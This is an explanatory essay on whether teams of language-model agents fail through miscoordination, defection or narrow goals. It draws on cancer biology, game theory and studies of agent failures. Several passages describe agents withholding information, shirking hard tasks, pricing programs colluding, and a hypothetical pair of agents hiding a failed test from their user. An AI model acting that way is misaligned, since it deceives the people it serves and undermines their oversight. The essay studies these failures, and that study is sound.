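# Do Teams of Language-Model Agents Fail by Defecting or by Miscoordinating?

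## Teams of language-model agents and the comparison with cells

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools so that it can act over many steps. An agent team, which research papers usually call a multi-agent system, is several such agents that work on one task or share one environment. Teams often fail at tasks that their members could do, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame ordinary miscoordination among agents that share a goal. Others compare such a team to a body whose cells have stopped cooperating, which is how many biologists understand cancer.

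Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, ran into a failure of this kind when it put many agents to work on one large software project, as Wilson Lin recounted in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). The agents had equal status and no leader. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task there and updated its status. A lock, which only one agent could hold at a time, was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task. But some agents kept the lock too long or never released it, and some wrote to the file without taking it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Lin's team then replaced the locks with a scheme that let any agent read the file but rejected an agent's write if the file had changed since it last read it. This was more robust, but it exposed a deeper problem. The agents avoided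 difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work churned for long stretches without progress.

The same behaviour could come from shirking or from the lack of a plan. Each agent may have chosen easy work so that it could leave the hard work to others and still share in whatever the group produced, as members of a student project sometimes do. Or all the agents may have been working towards the finished software, but none had the job of dividing up the hard problems. They would also have had a reason to make small changes, which are the least likely to conflict with someone else's when twenty agents edit the same code.

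Lin's team fixed the problem by splitting the agents into planners, which explore the code and write tasks, and workers, which take a task, finish it and ignore everything else. Hundreds of workers could then share one project, and in close to a week they wrote a web browser of over a million lines of code. Since the main change was to who decided what, this favours miscoordination as the explanation, but only slightly, because a manager who hands out tasks by name also prevents agents from shirking by leaving the hard part to others. Lin's team also experimented at length with models and prompts, so the improvement can't all be due to the new roles.

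Other failures are more clearly miscoordination. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (early 2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. While there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, each agent picked a different failing test. But compiling the Linux kernel is one giant task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. It would be strange to call this cheating, since each agent was doing the most useful thing it could find. To fix the problem, Carlini changed only the task, using a new test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random remainder with the new one, so that different agents met different bugs.

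### What an agent is and how people build teams

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts what it does next. It describes an agentic language model as a model plus the ordinary code around it, called the harness. The harness builds the prompt, calls outside tools, tracks the state of the work, and runs the model through repeated rounds of reasoning, acting and observing without a human steering each step.

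A model can use only its context, the text it has at a given moment, so an agent's information about its teammates is limited to what has reached that context through a message, a shared file or a note in a database. Carlini's harness started every session in a fresh container, and each new session had to work out the state of the work from progress files that earlier sessions had left. The members of a team are also often copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and underlying model, so agents in similar circumstances tend to act alike, including when they are wrong.

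The most common way to build a team is to put one agent in charge. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* calls this the orchestrator-subagent pattern: a lead agent starts specialised subagents and gives each a specific subtask. In the simplest version, a subagent ends once it returns its result. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes a variant in which workers stay alive, claim successive tasks from a shared queue and become more expert over time. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Lance Martin and colleagues (2026) used one lead and 999 helpers. They gave the team a list of 60 mathematical statements, a database for claiming tasks and sharing notes, and no further guidance on how to organise itself. The team produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Earlier attempts with fewer agents had failed because the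 agents lost track of the project's state.

A builder can instead give peers fixed roles. In Carlini's team, one agent merged duplicate code, another worked on the compiler's speed and another wrote documentation. Or the peers can share a workspace and coordinate among themselves, as Cursor's first agents did. It is unclear how much the choice matters. It mattered a great deal for Cursor, but Anthropic found little difference when it had swarms of agents write a fantasy game under three prompts. One prompt let the agents form their own teams, one prescribed the teams and one appointed a chief executive, and the games were bad under all three. The model generation, by contrast, strikingly changed how the agents worked together.

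In looser groups, each agent serves a different person, and the agents must share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four such settings in *Worse Together*, and in all four the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. These agents' goals can differ because their instructions differ, which was not the case in Cursor's and Carlini's teams.

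People use teams despite these problems because teams can do things that a single agent cannot. Agents can work on separate pieces at the same time, and each can limit its context to its own piece, whereas one agent working in sequence would carry the record of every earlier step. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites an Anthropic research system in which a team beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test and cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. The team also used 3.75 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), so part of the gain came from more computation. Epoch AI argues, however, that a single agent could not have used that many tokens in one context.

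In a comparison by Anthropic, a swarm of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security holes in 15 open-source projects, while agents of the same model working separately found 21. The raw totals exaggerate the benefit of teamwork, because the swarm used about four times the tokens and roughly half of its finds were outside the directories where the separate agents were told to look. Inside those directories, the two methods cost about the same per find. The task was also an easy one for a team, since one agent's missed bug does no harm to another's work. Teams can do worse than a single agent when the parts of a task depend on one another. *CooperBench* (2026) reports a "curse of coordination", in which cooperating coding agents do much worse than one agent with the same total workload.

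### How cells cooperate, and cancer as cheating

Animals and plants face a version of the same problem on a far larger scale. Their ancestors were single cells that lived independently. Cells formed bodies either by coming together, as slime moulds do, or, far more often, by staying attached after dividing. A human body holds about 30 trillion cells, and biologists ask what keeps them working for the whole body.

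In *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* (Scientific American, 2021), Athena Aktipis, a psychologist at Arizona State University who studies cooperation, explains what cells can do together that they cannot do alone. They share nutrients and chemical signals, which lets the body grow large and resist predators. They divide labour, so that some build a stomach and others a leg. They also maintain the fluid and tissue around them, which helps them live longer. Cooperation also requires restraint. A normal cell divides only when growth signals from its neighbours permit it, and a damaged cell kills itself, a process called apoptosis. The gene TP53 plays a large part in this restraint. It receives signals about mutations and faulty proteins from elsewhere in the cell, and in response it can halt the cell's division and start repairs. If the repairs are not enough, it triggers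 the cell's death.

Cancer cells break each of these rules. They divide when they should not and survive when they should die. They grow extra blood vessels to draw more nutrients, stop doing the specialised work of their tissue, and pollute or digest their surroundings. In Aktipis's view, "cheating is not merely a metaphor for cancer" but a literal description of what the cells do. In biology, a cheat is an individual that gains a reproductive advantage by exploiting the cooperation of others, and the word implies no motive. A cell that takes more than its share and divides faster leaves more descendants, which inherit its behaviour, so natural selection within the body favours cheats. Capp and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* that a group of cells becomes a stable individual only if something limits variation and selection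 among the cells, so that selection can act on whole bodies instead.

Several findings support this account. Large, long-lived animals have more cells that could become cancerous and more time for that to happen, yet in the records that Aktipis's group collected from zoos and veterinarians, their cancer rates are essentially the same as those of small, short-lived animals. Elephants have 40 copies of their version of TP53, where humans have two, and their lineage gained copies as its members evolved to be larger. This is what one would expect if bodies have to police their cells and bigger bodies need more policing. In 2019 work that Aktipis describes, Anna Trigos and her colleagues examined mutated genes in tumours from more than 9,000 patients and found that the damage often fell on genes that regulate cooperation among cells. Cheating cells can also cooperate with each other, which complicates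 the account. Tumour cells produce growth factors for one another and help hide one another from the immune system, and in one study, groups of them in the bloodstream were 23 to 50 times more likely than single cells to seed new tumours.

### Who has compared AI with cells

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has done the most to bring cancer into discussions of machine intelligence. Unlike Aktipis, he puts first the cancer cell's loss of connection to its tissue. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (Moreddu and Levin, 2025) describes a cancer cell as one that has disconnected from the tissue's electrical and chemical network. Its goals then shrink to the scale of those its single-celled ancestors could pursue, and the rest of the body becomes an environment for it to exploit. Most of the paper uses this account as a source of engineering ideas. For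 example, a sensor network might survive the loss of its central server by forming small networks of its own, much as a cancer survives by spreading.

They argue that robots and computers cannot at present suffer anything like cancer, because their parts are passive, with "no significant agendas of their own". A team of language-model agents could be an exception, since each agent can plan, use tools and work towards the goals in its instructions. It is unclear whether that amounts to an agenda of the agent's own, and much of the comparison with cells depends on the answer. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) makes the broader claim that as a system's goals grow wider, it also gains new ways to break down, including cancer.

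Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) likens advanced AI agents to living things under natural selection, and the dangerous ones to selfish or invasive species. He concludes that aligning one AI with one person is not enough, and that people will need a mix of social and technical measures against conflict and defection among AIs. His analogy is with whole organisms competing in the open, so it is at best loosely related to the comparison with cells in one body, but both require more successful variants to leave more copies.

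*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses the comparison with cells more modestly, remarking that it would be hard to infer the eventual existence of vertebrates from one cell. It shows formally that two agents can each be safe on every input while the pair is not, and this can happen without either agent cheating. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that across 12 business and software tasks, teams met their business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. Their explanation doesn't require cheating either. They point to subagents that reason about a narrow piece of the problem and lose the constraints that apply to the whole, and to well-behaved agents that fail to correct the others. The first of these resembles Levin's shrunken goals, although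 here the division of labour causes the shrinking.

These writers and experiments leave three explanations for why agent teams fail. The first is that the agents coordinate poorly. They all work for the shared goal but fail to fit their actions together. The second is that some agents defect. They know they could cooperate but choose their own gain over the group's. The third is that the agents' goals are too narrow. Each agent works faithfully toward an outcome limited to its own part of the task, and none works for the whole.

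## How cheating, defection and miscoordination differ

Choosing between these explanations requires definitions of cheating and miscoordination. Biologists and game theorists both define their terms precisely, but they use some of the same words for different things. Biologists compare how well individuals reproduce and ignore motives. Game theorists compare what each player stood to gain from the choices it had. If an agent contributes nothing because its tools are broken, a biologist would call it a defector, while a game theorist would say that it never had a choice.

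### What makes a microbe a cheat

Leeks, West and Ghoul (2021), in *The evolution of cheating in viruses*, define cooperation as a trait that increases another individual's lifetime reproductive success and that evolved at least partly because it does so. The condition about evolution rules out accidental benefits. Some bacteria cooperate when iron is scarce by releasing siderophores, molecules that collect iron any nearby cell can absorb. A cell that makes no siderophores saves the resources needed to produce them and still gets the iron. It is a cheat if this benefits it and harms the producers. Cheating is a matter of degree, since a cell that makes some siderophores but fewer than its neighbours can be a cheat relative to them.

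Experiments on the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* show how to measure this. When its food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority become spores and the rest die or stay as they are. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024), in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, count the spores that each strain makes alone and in a mixture. A defector makes significantly fewer spores alone than the normal strain does. An exploiter turns a larger proportion of its cells into spores in a mixture than it does alone. A cheat is a defector that gains so much from exploiting its partner that it ends up ahead of it. The measure is

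W = log₁₀(defector's spores ÷ defector's starting cells) − log₁₀(partner's spores ÷ partner's starting cells).

If one in 100 of the defector's cells and one in 1,000 of its partner's become spores, W is −2 − (−3) = 1, a tenfold advantage for the defector. If W is zero or less, the defector isn't a cheat, however much it gained from being mixed with its partner.

The same strain can cheat in one situation and not in another. Schaal's team grew a cooperator and two defector strains in rich or poor medium for four days, then mixed one defector cell with every nine cooperators and starved them. The earlier diet had no detectable effect on how many spores a strain made alone. But in mixtures, one defector strain cheated only on cooperators that had grown in rich medium, and the other cheated unless both partners had grown in poor medium. Cheating therefore depended on which strains were paired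 and how they had been grown. Tests on software agents probably have the same limit, so a result for one model, partner and task may not hold for others.

An earlier experiment shows that a defector can exploit its parent strain without being a cheat. In *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance and limits effects of a defector mutation*, Schaal, Yu and colleagues (2022) disrupted one signalling gene in the same way in five strains. This had no significant effect on spore production in the laboratory strain, so it did not create a defector. The four wild strains became severe defectors, making at most about 1% of their parents' spores when alone. When mixed with its parent, each defector made spores about as efficiently as the parent did. These mutants were therefore exploiters, but they were not cheats because they gained no significant advantage over their parents.

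Biologists disagree about whether a cheat must do harm. Leeks and colleagues require that the cooperator do worse in the mixture than alone. Schaal's team (2024) does not, although they expect such harm to be common. Biologists agree more widely that a poor contributor is not necessarily a cheat. Jones, Afkhami and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaters must prosper*, reviewed several well-studied partnerships between species and found many low-quality partners, but very little evidence from reproductive success that any of them were cheats.

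Counting each agent's contributions can also miss cheating. *The evolution of manipulative cheating* (Liu, West and colleagues, 2022) presents models in which natural selection can favour individuals that make others behave less selfishly and benefit from it. The counterpart among software agents would be one that talks its teammates into doing its work. A researcher who measured only how much each agent said and did might well mistake it for a keen collaborator.

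Ghoul, Griffin and West, in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, acknowledge the complaint that the word "cheating" misleadingly implies intent, but defend the word by treating the individual as if it were maximising something. This is reasonable for bacteria because selection leaves survivors that behave as though they had worked out the best strategy. To apply the spore test to software agents, whether or not they undergo selection, a researcher would have to replace offspring with some payoff, such as a score or a share of a computing budget.

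### Three games and the ways to fail in them

Leeks and colleagues describe the bacteria's problem with a standard model, the public goods game. Each of N members can put resources into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of M and is split equally, so a member gets back M/N units for each unit it contributes. If M/N is less than one, each member does best by contributing nothing, even though all would do better if everyone contributed.

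Suppose two members have 4 units each, and M is 1.5. If both contribute everything, the pot grows from 8 to 12 and each receives 6. If only one contributes, the pot grows from 4 to 6 and each receives 3, but the member who held back also keeps its original 4 and finishes with 7. If neither contributes, each keeps 4. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B contributes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
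| **A contributes** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A holds back** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains 1 by holding back, whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own payoffs get 4 each instead of 6. Defection means choosing one's own gain over the group's when cooperation was available and understood. The player who finishes with 7 is also free-riding, which means taking a share of what others produce without contributing. But a player that misread the rules might hold back too, so the payoffs alone are not enough to prove defection.

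"Understood" is an awkward word to apply to software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses words such as "competing" and "colluding" for patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like intent. Understanding can be defined in a similarly practical way, so that an agent understands the game if it can state the payoffs correctly and changes its choice sensibly when they change.

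In the next game, two cars must clear a path for an ambulance. The game has two good outcomes, because the ambulance gets through if both cars pull over to the left or both pull over to the right.

| | B pulls left | B pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **A pulls left** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A pulls right** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Both drivers have the same payoff in every cell, so neither can gain at the other's expense and defection is impossible. They can still fail by choosing different sides. This is miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to combine their actions well.

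*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested miscoordination between language models. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions, the result does not show how often agents with incompatible habits meet. But it does show that agents with the same goal can fail most of the time just because their habits differ.

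With slightly different payoffs, a failure can involve both miscoordination and a clash of interests. Suppose A got 5 and B got 3 when both pulled left, and A got 3 and B got 5 when both pulled right. Each driver would still prefer any match to a mismatch, but they would disagree about which match. If each insisted on its preferred side, both would get nothing, partly because they failed to coordinate and partly because they wanted different things.

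In the third game, each agent holds a fact that the other needs to finish a task worth 10, and an agent can send its fact without lowering its own payoff.

| | B sends | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends** | 10, 10 | 0, 10 |
| **A withholds** | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |

A's payoff depends entirely on what B does, so A neither gains nor loses by sending. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a larger environment on this principle and instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Helping does not change an agent's own payoff, and they call this mismatch with the instruction the "instruction-utility gap". An agent that follows the instruction will always send, while one that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to send or to withhold.

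Withholding in this game is therefore not defection in the strict sense, because it does not raise the agent's own payoff. An agent that withholds may be confused or indifferent, or it may want something that the payoff table leaves out, such as beating the other agent. Withholding increases A's lead over B by 10 whatever B does, so an agent that cares about rank would always withhold. In a game with many rounds, an agent might also keep a fact back to trade later. So if agents understand that helping is free and still refuse, this is better evidence of an unwanted goal than a refusal in a prisoner's dilemma, where any player that maximised its own payoff would refuse.

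### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals agree. When people want cooperation and the agents fail to cooperate, the failure is miscoordination if their goals are identical and conflict if their goals overlap only partly. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when pricing programs keep prices high together. After German petrol stations adopted such programs, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Agents with completely opposed goals have no reason to cooperate, because one can gain only what another loses. Hammond and colleagues discuss failures caused by incompetence, or by weaknesses that attackers exploit, separately from these three categories.

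Conflict here means any outcome, among agents with partly different goals, that could be improved for at least one agent without making another worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the outcome where both agents get 4 is conflict because both could have had 6. The outcome where A gets 7 and B gets 3 does not count, because any other outcome would leave A worse off, even though the total of 10 is below the 12 they could have produced together. Taken literally, the definition therefore covers mutual defection but not a lone free-rider among cooperators, which is the case biologists study most.

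Agents that collude can cooperate well with one another, as tumour cells do when they shield one another from the immune system. Two agents that agreed to hide a failed test from their user would have coordinated successfully, but they would have seriously failed the user.

Two agents have identical goals only if they rank every outcome the same way, as teammates do if they win or lose together. Agents competing for a prize that only one can win want the same kind of thing, but they rank the outcomes differently. Two coding agents that are each instructed to "make your own tests pass" also have different goals, because an edit can help one agent's tests and break the other's. Each has a local end, a goal that concerns one agent or its subtask and can diverge from the shared goal. It is also an assigned end, because it comes from the instructions rather than from the agent's training.

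The explanation from narrow goals fits here. Hammond and colleagues would have to classify a collision between the two coding agents as conflict, but neither agent defected. Each followed its instructions, and the fault lies with whoever divided up the work.

Classifying a failure thus depends on the agents' goals, which can be hard to establish for language-model agents. The instructions state one goal, but training may have left the model with habits that amount to another. If ten agents are all instructed to maximise the team's revenue and one hoards information, the failure is miscoordination according to their instructions, but the hoarder's behaviour suggests conflict. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, whereas more capable systems could make conflict and collusion worse.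 A company that mistakes conflict for miscoordination might therefore wait for a better model to fix its team, when that model could hoard information more effectively.

### One silence, four possible causes

Suppose one agent maintains a shop's price database and another writes the billing program. The database agent switches the prices from dollars to cents without telling the billing agent, which still assumes dollars and charges every customer a hundred times too much. The log shows that the database agent had information the billing agent needed and didn't send it.

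The database agent may have gained by keeping quiet. Perhaps its score depended only on how quickly it finished its own task, and writing a message would have used up a step. If it knew the message would help the team but kept quiet to get a better score, it defected.

Or the agent may not have known that a billing program needed the fact, because nothing in its context mentioned one. It would then have fully shared the team's goal and still failed, which is miscoordination.

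Third, the agent may have known about the billing program but misjudged the consequences. It might have assumed that the billing agent would read the database's documentation, or that the program would convert the units automatically. This is also miscoordination if the two agents have the same goal, but telling the agent who its teammates are would not help, because it already knew.

Finally, the agent may have had instructions that ruled out this message. A rule against discussing price data with other agents, written to protect confidential information, would forbid it, as would an instruction to message only the team's lead. In that case the agent was obedient, and its assigned goal conflicted with the shared one.

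The biologists' test does not distinguish between these causes. If the database agent scored better than the billing agent because it saved a step, it came out ahead by contributing less, whatever the reason for its silence. Knowing this is enough for someone studying which bacterial strains will spread, but it is of little use to an engineer deciding whether to change the scoring, the information, the model or the rules. Causes can also combine, as when an agent that gains slightly by saying nothing puts less effort into finding out who needs to know.

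### Tests that separate the causes

An experimenter who can rerun the team can learn more in several ways. Each column of the table shows the result to expect from the database agent if only the cause at the top of that column is present.

| Test | It gains by silence | It did not know of the need | It misjudged the consequences | It has orders to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Change the payoff** so that sharing pays | Shares | Little change | May share, if the payment makes it think again | Depends on whether the payment outweighs the order |
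| **State the procedure**: report every change of units | May still hold back | Shares | Shares | Has two instructions that clash |
| **Open a channel** so that teammates can ask | May still hold back | Shares if someone asks | Probably shares if someone asks | Declines |
| **Automate one side**, so that software asks for every fact a teammate needs | May still hold back | Shares | Probably shares | Declines |
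| **Read the stated reasoning** | Mentions an advantage | Does not mention the teammate's need | Makes a wrong prediction | Cites the order |

Orders to keep quiet are the easiest cause to check, because whoever wrote the agents' instructions can read them, delete the suspect line and run the team again.

Changing the payoff is the most direct test for defection. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose each player received the group's total instead of its own winnings. Each would then get 12 if both contributed, 10 if one did and 8 if neither did, so contributing would always add 2 to a player's payoff. If the players still held back, the wish for a higher payoff could not explain it. A smaller change is enough where helping is free. Yadav and colleagues added a bonus of $1,000 for each fact an agent shared, when a finished task was worth $10,000. In the table for that game, this adds 1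 to the sender's payoff, so a self-interested agent would now send.

An agent that starts to share when offered a bonus was evidently able to share before, but this doesn't show that it was holding out for a reward. It could also have misjudged the consequences of not sharing and learned from the bonus that sharing is important. A bonus that has no effect is just as hard to interpret. Payoffs in these experiments are usually numbers in the agent's prompt, and a model that ignores them may be generous, confused or inattentive. It would help to run another version in which the prompt stresses the importance of sharing but offers no bonus.

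Telling agents the procedure for cooperating partly separates miscoordination from defection. Yadav and colleagues gave their agents three rules: request all the information you need, send information to those who have requested it, and submit each task as soon as you can. The payoffs stayed the same, so improvement suggests that the agents had not worked out what cooperation involved. This is weaker evidence against defection than it looks, because a model trained to follow instructions may obey a specific order to send information and still neglect a vague one to cooperate. The test also works only when the experimenter knows the right procedure in advance, which is rarely the case in a large software project.

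Letting agents communicate should help most when their interests agree. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same preferences can coordinate by having one announce what it will do and the others follow, because nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, A can promise to contribute and still gain 1 by breaking the promise. So if conversation fixes a failure, that is evidence of miscoordination, though not conclusive, because over many rounds a selfish agent may keep its promises to avoid retaliation. If conversation doesn't help, that is little evidence either way, because agents must first notice that there is something to discuss. A database agent that doesn't know about the billing program, for example, won't raise the subject of cents.

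Automating one side of the exchange removes this difficulty. In an experiment by Yadav and colleagues, software made every necessary request and the agents only had to respond. An agent that receives a clear request and doesn't answer can't have been unaware of the need, but it might have lost track of the request among dozens of others, sent the wrong item or believed that someone else had dealt with it. In the reverse arrangement, software answers every request, which tests whether the agents can ask for what they need and finish their work once they have it. Together, the two arrangements show which side of the exchange is failing. They don't reveal a motive, although it is reasonable to suspect defection when an agent does everything else well and fails only at giving.

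An experimenter can test whether rivalry is the motive by hiding the agents' scores from one another. Yadav and colleagues hid the agents' revenue from one another, but also removed public system messages and each agent's memory of its own earlier thoughts, so a change in behaviour could have come from any of the three. Hiding only the scores would be a cleaner test.

The last test is to read the stated reasoning, the text that many models write before they act. Only this test can show a motive in words, and an experimenter can apply it to a past failure without running the team again. Yadav and colleagues searched their agents' private notes for explicit plans to withhold information and for the language of leverage and bargaining. They concede that such text may rationalise a choice rather than determine it. A model may also write about bargaining because its training data includes a lot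 of text about negotiation, and then send the fact anyway. Stated reasoning is more convincing when it predicts what the agent does next. For example, if an agent writes that it is withholding a fact to trade, an experimenter can make trading impossible and check whether the agent then shares the fact.

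## The case that agent teams fail through poor coordination

On this view, the members of a failing team all want the same result, but they repeat work, act on wrong guesses about what the others are doing, and stop without checking the outcome. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, note that theorists of multi-agent systems identified communication and the overhead of coordination as central difficulties decades before language-model agents existed.

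If agent teams fail through poor coordination, they should fail often even when no member could gain from the failure. They should also improve when a builder gives them clearer roles, better procedures or more information but leaves each agent's incentives unchanged. Most of the evidence on both points comes from teams that share a single task.

### What went wrong in 1,642 runs

The largest collection of failures comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,642 traces, which are full records of what the agents in a run wrote and did, from seven software frameworks for building agent teams. Some of these frameworks imitate a company. In ChatDev, for example, language models play a chief executive, a technology chief, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. The teams wrote programs, solved mathematics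 problems or did general tasks such as web research, and most of them ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or older models. The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but these rates can't be used to rank them because each framework faced different tasks.

Six annotators, working without a preset list of failures, read 150 traces from five of the frameworks, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and wrote down whatever went wrong. They compared and merged their descriptions until new traces added nothing, a method that social scientists call grounded theory. This took each annotator more than 20 hours. Three annotators then labelled the same five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. They did this three times, with new traces each time, and ended up with 14 failure modes in three groups.

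By the final rounds, their agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two annotators who agree on 94% of labels, when guessing would produce 50% agreement, have a kappa of (0.94 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.88. Human annotators reached 0.79 on two frameworks that had not been used to write the definitions. OpenAI's model o1 then labelled the whole collection. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77, and it missed about a quarter of the failures the humans had marked.

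Other researchers have found it harder to agree. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators sorted 536 team failures using a different set of categories, and all three chose the same combination in only 52% of cases (kappa 0.57). Their least reliable category, at 0.37, was repeated or stalled progress, which is close to the most common Berkeley mode. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), agreement between annotators, measured on a similar scale, was 0.72 on which agent was responsible for a failure and 0.64 on which step was decisive. The Berkeley figure is probably near the highest achievable, because it comes from a handful of traces and annotators who had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements.

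The table gives each mode's share, from the third version of the paper; earlier versions have different figures. One run can contain several failures, and the shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of recorded failures rather than of runs.

| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** (44.2%) | Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising that the task is over | 12.4% |
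| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| **Misalignment between agents** (32.4%) | Reasoning one way and acting another | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
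| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| **Verification** (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Of the 14 failure modes, withholding information most resembles defection, and it is the rarest. Repeated steps were about 18 times as common. The gap was wider when Cemri and colleagues ran two frameworks on the open models Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, where repetition occurred in 327 of 400 traces and withholding in two. An agent that repeats a finished step saves no effort and takes nothing from its teammates, so it is hard to see how a defector would benefit.

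Withholding information may still matter more than its share suggests. In a comparison of successful and failed runs of ChatDev and another framework, MetaGPT, it appeared only in the failed runs. It is also easy to miss, because an annotator reading thousands of lines has to notice that an agent had a fact and didn't mention it.

### Two failures that could pass for cheating

ChatDev divides software development into stages and assigns two agents to each. They talk until one writes a marker that ends the conversation. In some runs, the agent acting as chief product officer ended its discussion with the chief executive agent before they had dealt with all the customer's constraints. Cemri and colleagues class this as stepping outside an assigned role. In a human company, the same behavior might well be an employee cutting corners at the firm's expense.

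The product officer, however, had nothing to gain by finishing early, since it had no other work waiting and no score of its own. ChatDev's prompts for the other roles describe the agents as sharing an interest in completing the customer's task. The product officer may have learned in training to wrap up quickly, but that would be a flaw in any agent, alone or in a team, and would not give it an advantage over the chief executive. Poor role design better explains the failure, because the framework let either agent end the conversation and the chief executive's original prompt did not mention any authority over when to stop.

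The other case comes from HyperAgent, a framework in which a Planner sends work to a Navigator, which finds the relevant code, and to agents that edit and run it. The team had to stop Pylint, a program that checks Python code, from printing a long technical trace when a user typed an unknown option. The Navigator found the function responsible and wrote a corrected version, but its message to the Planner contained only the file name, the function name and some code excerpts. The Planner then began investigating how to change the error handling.

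The Navigator was probably not trying to save effort, since it had written the fix before leaving it out. It might have kept to its role of locating code and told the Planner only what the Planner needed from a Navigator, which would fit the explanation from narrow goals. Alternatively, the fix may have been lost when the Navigator's final answer was turned into a message, since the log shows the fix in the text marked as that answer. Either way, there is no sign that the Navigator had a motive to hide it.

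The Pylint case also shows that the failure modes can be hard to tell apart. The annotators classified it as reasoning one way and acting another, but they classified a very similar HyperAgent run as withholding information. In that run, the Navigator thought of a possible fix for a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib and did not pass it on. Some of the 13.2% classified as reasoning one way and acting another could therefore belong with the 0.85% classified as withholding information.

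### What better roles and checks achieved

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev without changing its model. They rewrote the prompts so that only a superior could end a conversation, and told the testing agent to check edge cases. In a separate change, they turned the one-way sequence of stages into a loop. The loop ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, or after a maximum number of rounds.

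On a set of 32 programming tasks, the number of working programs rose from 8 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%) with the new prompts and 13 (40.6%) with the loop, gains of only three and five programs. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the same changes raised success only from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%.

Results with the AG2 framework were mixed. The researchers ran 200 school mathematics problems six times with each setup. A clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer raised accuracy by about five percentage points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier raised it by a similar amount with GPT-4o (from 84.25% to 88.83%), but with GPT-4 the gain was under one point and could have been due to chance.

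These gains support the view that design matters, since the researchers got them without changing the agents' incentives, of which there were none. But taking away the product officer's power to end a conversation would also have stopped a lazy product officer, just as Cursor's planners would have stopped lazy workers. Better checking also catches mistakes whether they come from poor coordination or from one agent's incompetence. Cemri and colleagues say the gains were not substantial and the teams still failed too often.

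### How much of it is about teammates

Cemri and colleagues attribute the misalignment group to a collapse of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) looked at how often this explanation fits by trying to turn the Berkeley failures into test questions about what a teammate knew and what the agent should therefore have done. A trace qualified only if an agent had failed to take into account a teammate's identifiable role, belief or intention. The trace also had to contain enough evidence to identify a better action and yield a question with a reasonably clear answer. In one qualifying trace, an agent that ran Spotify asked for an access token, and its supervisor looked for the account passwords instead.

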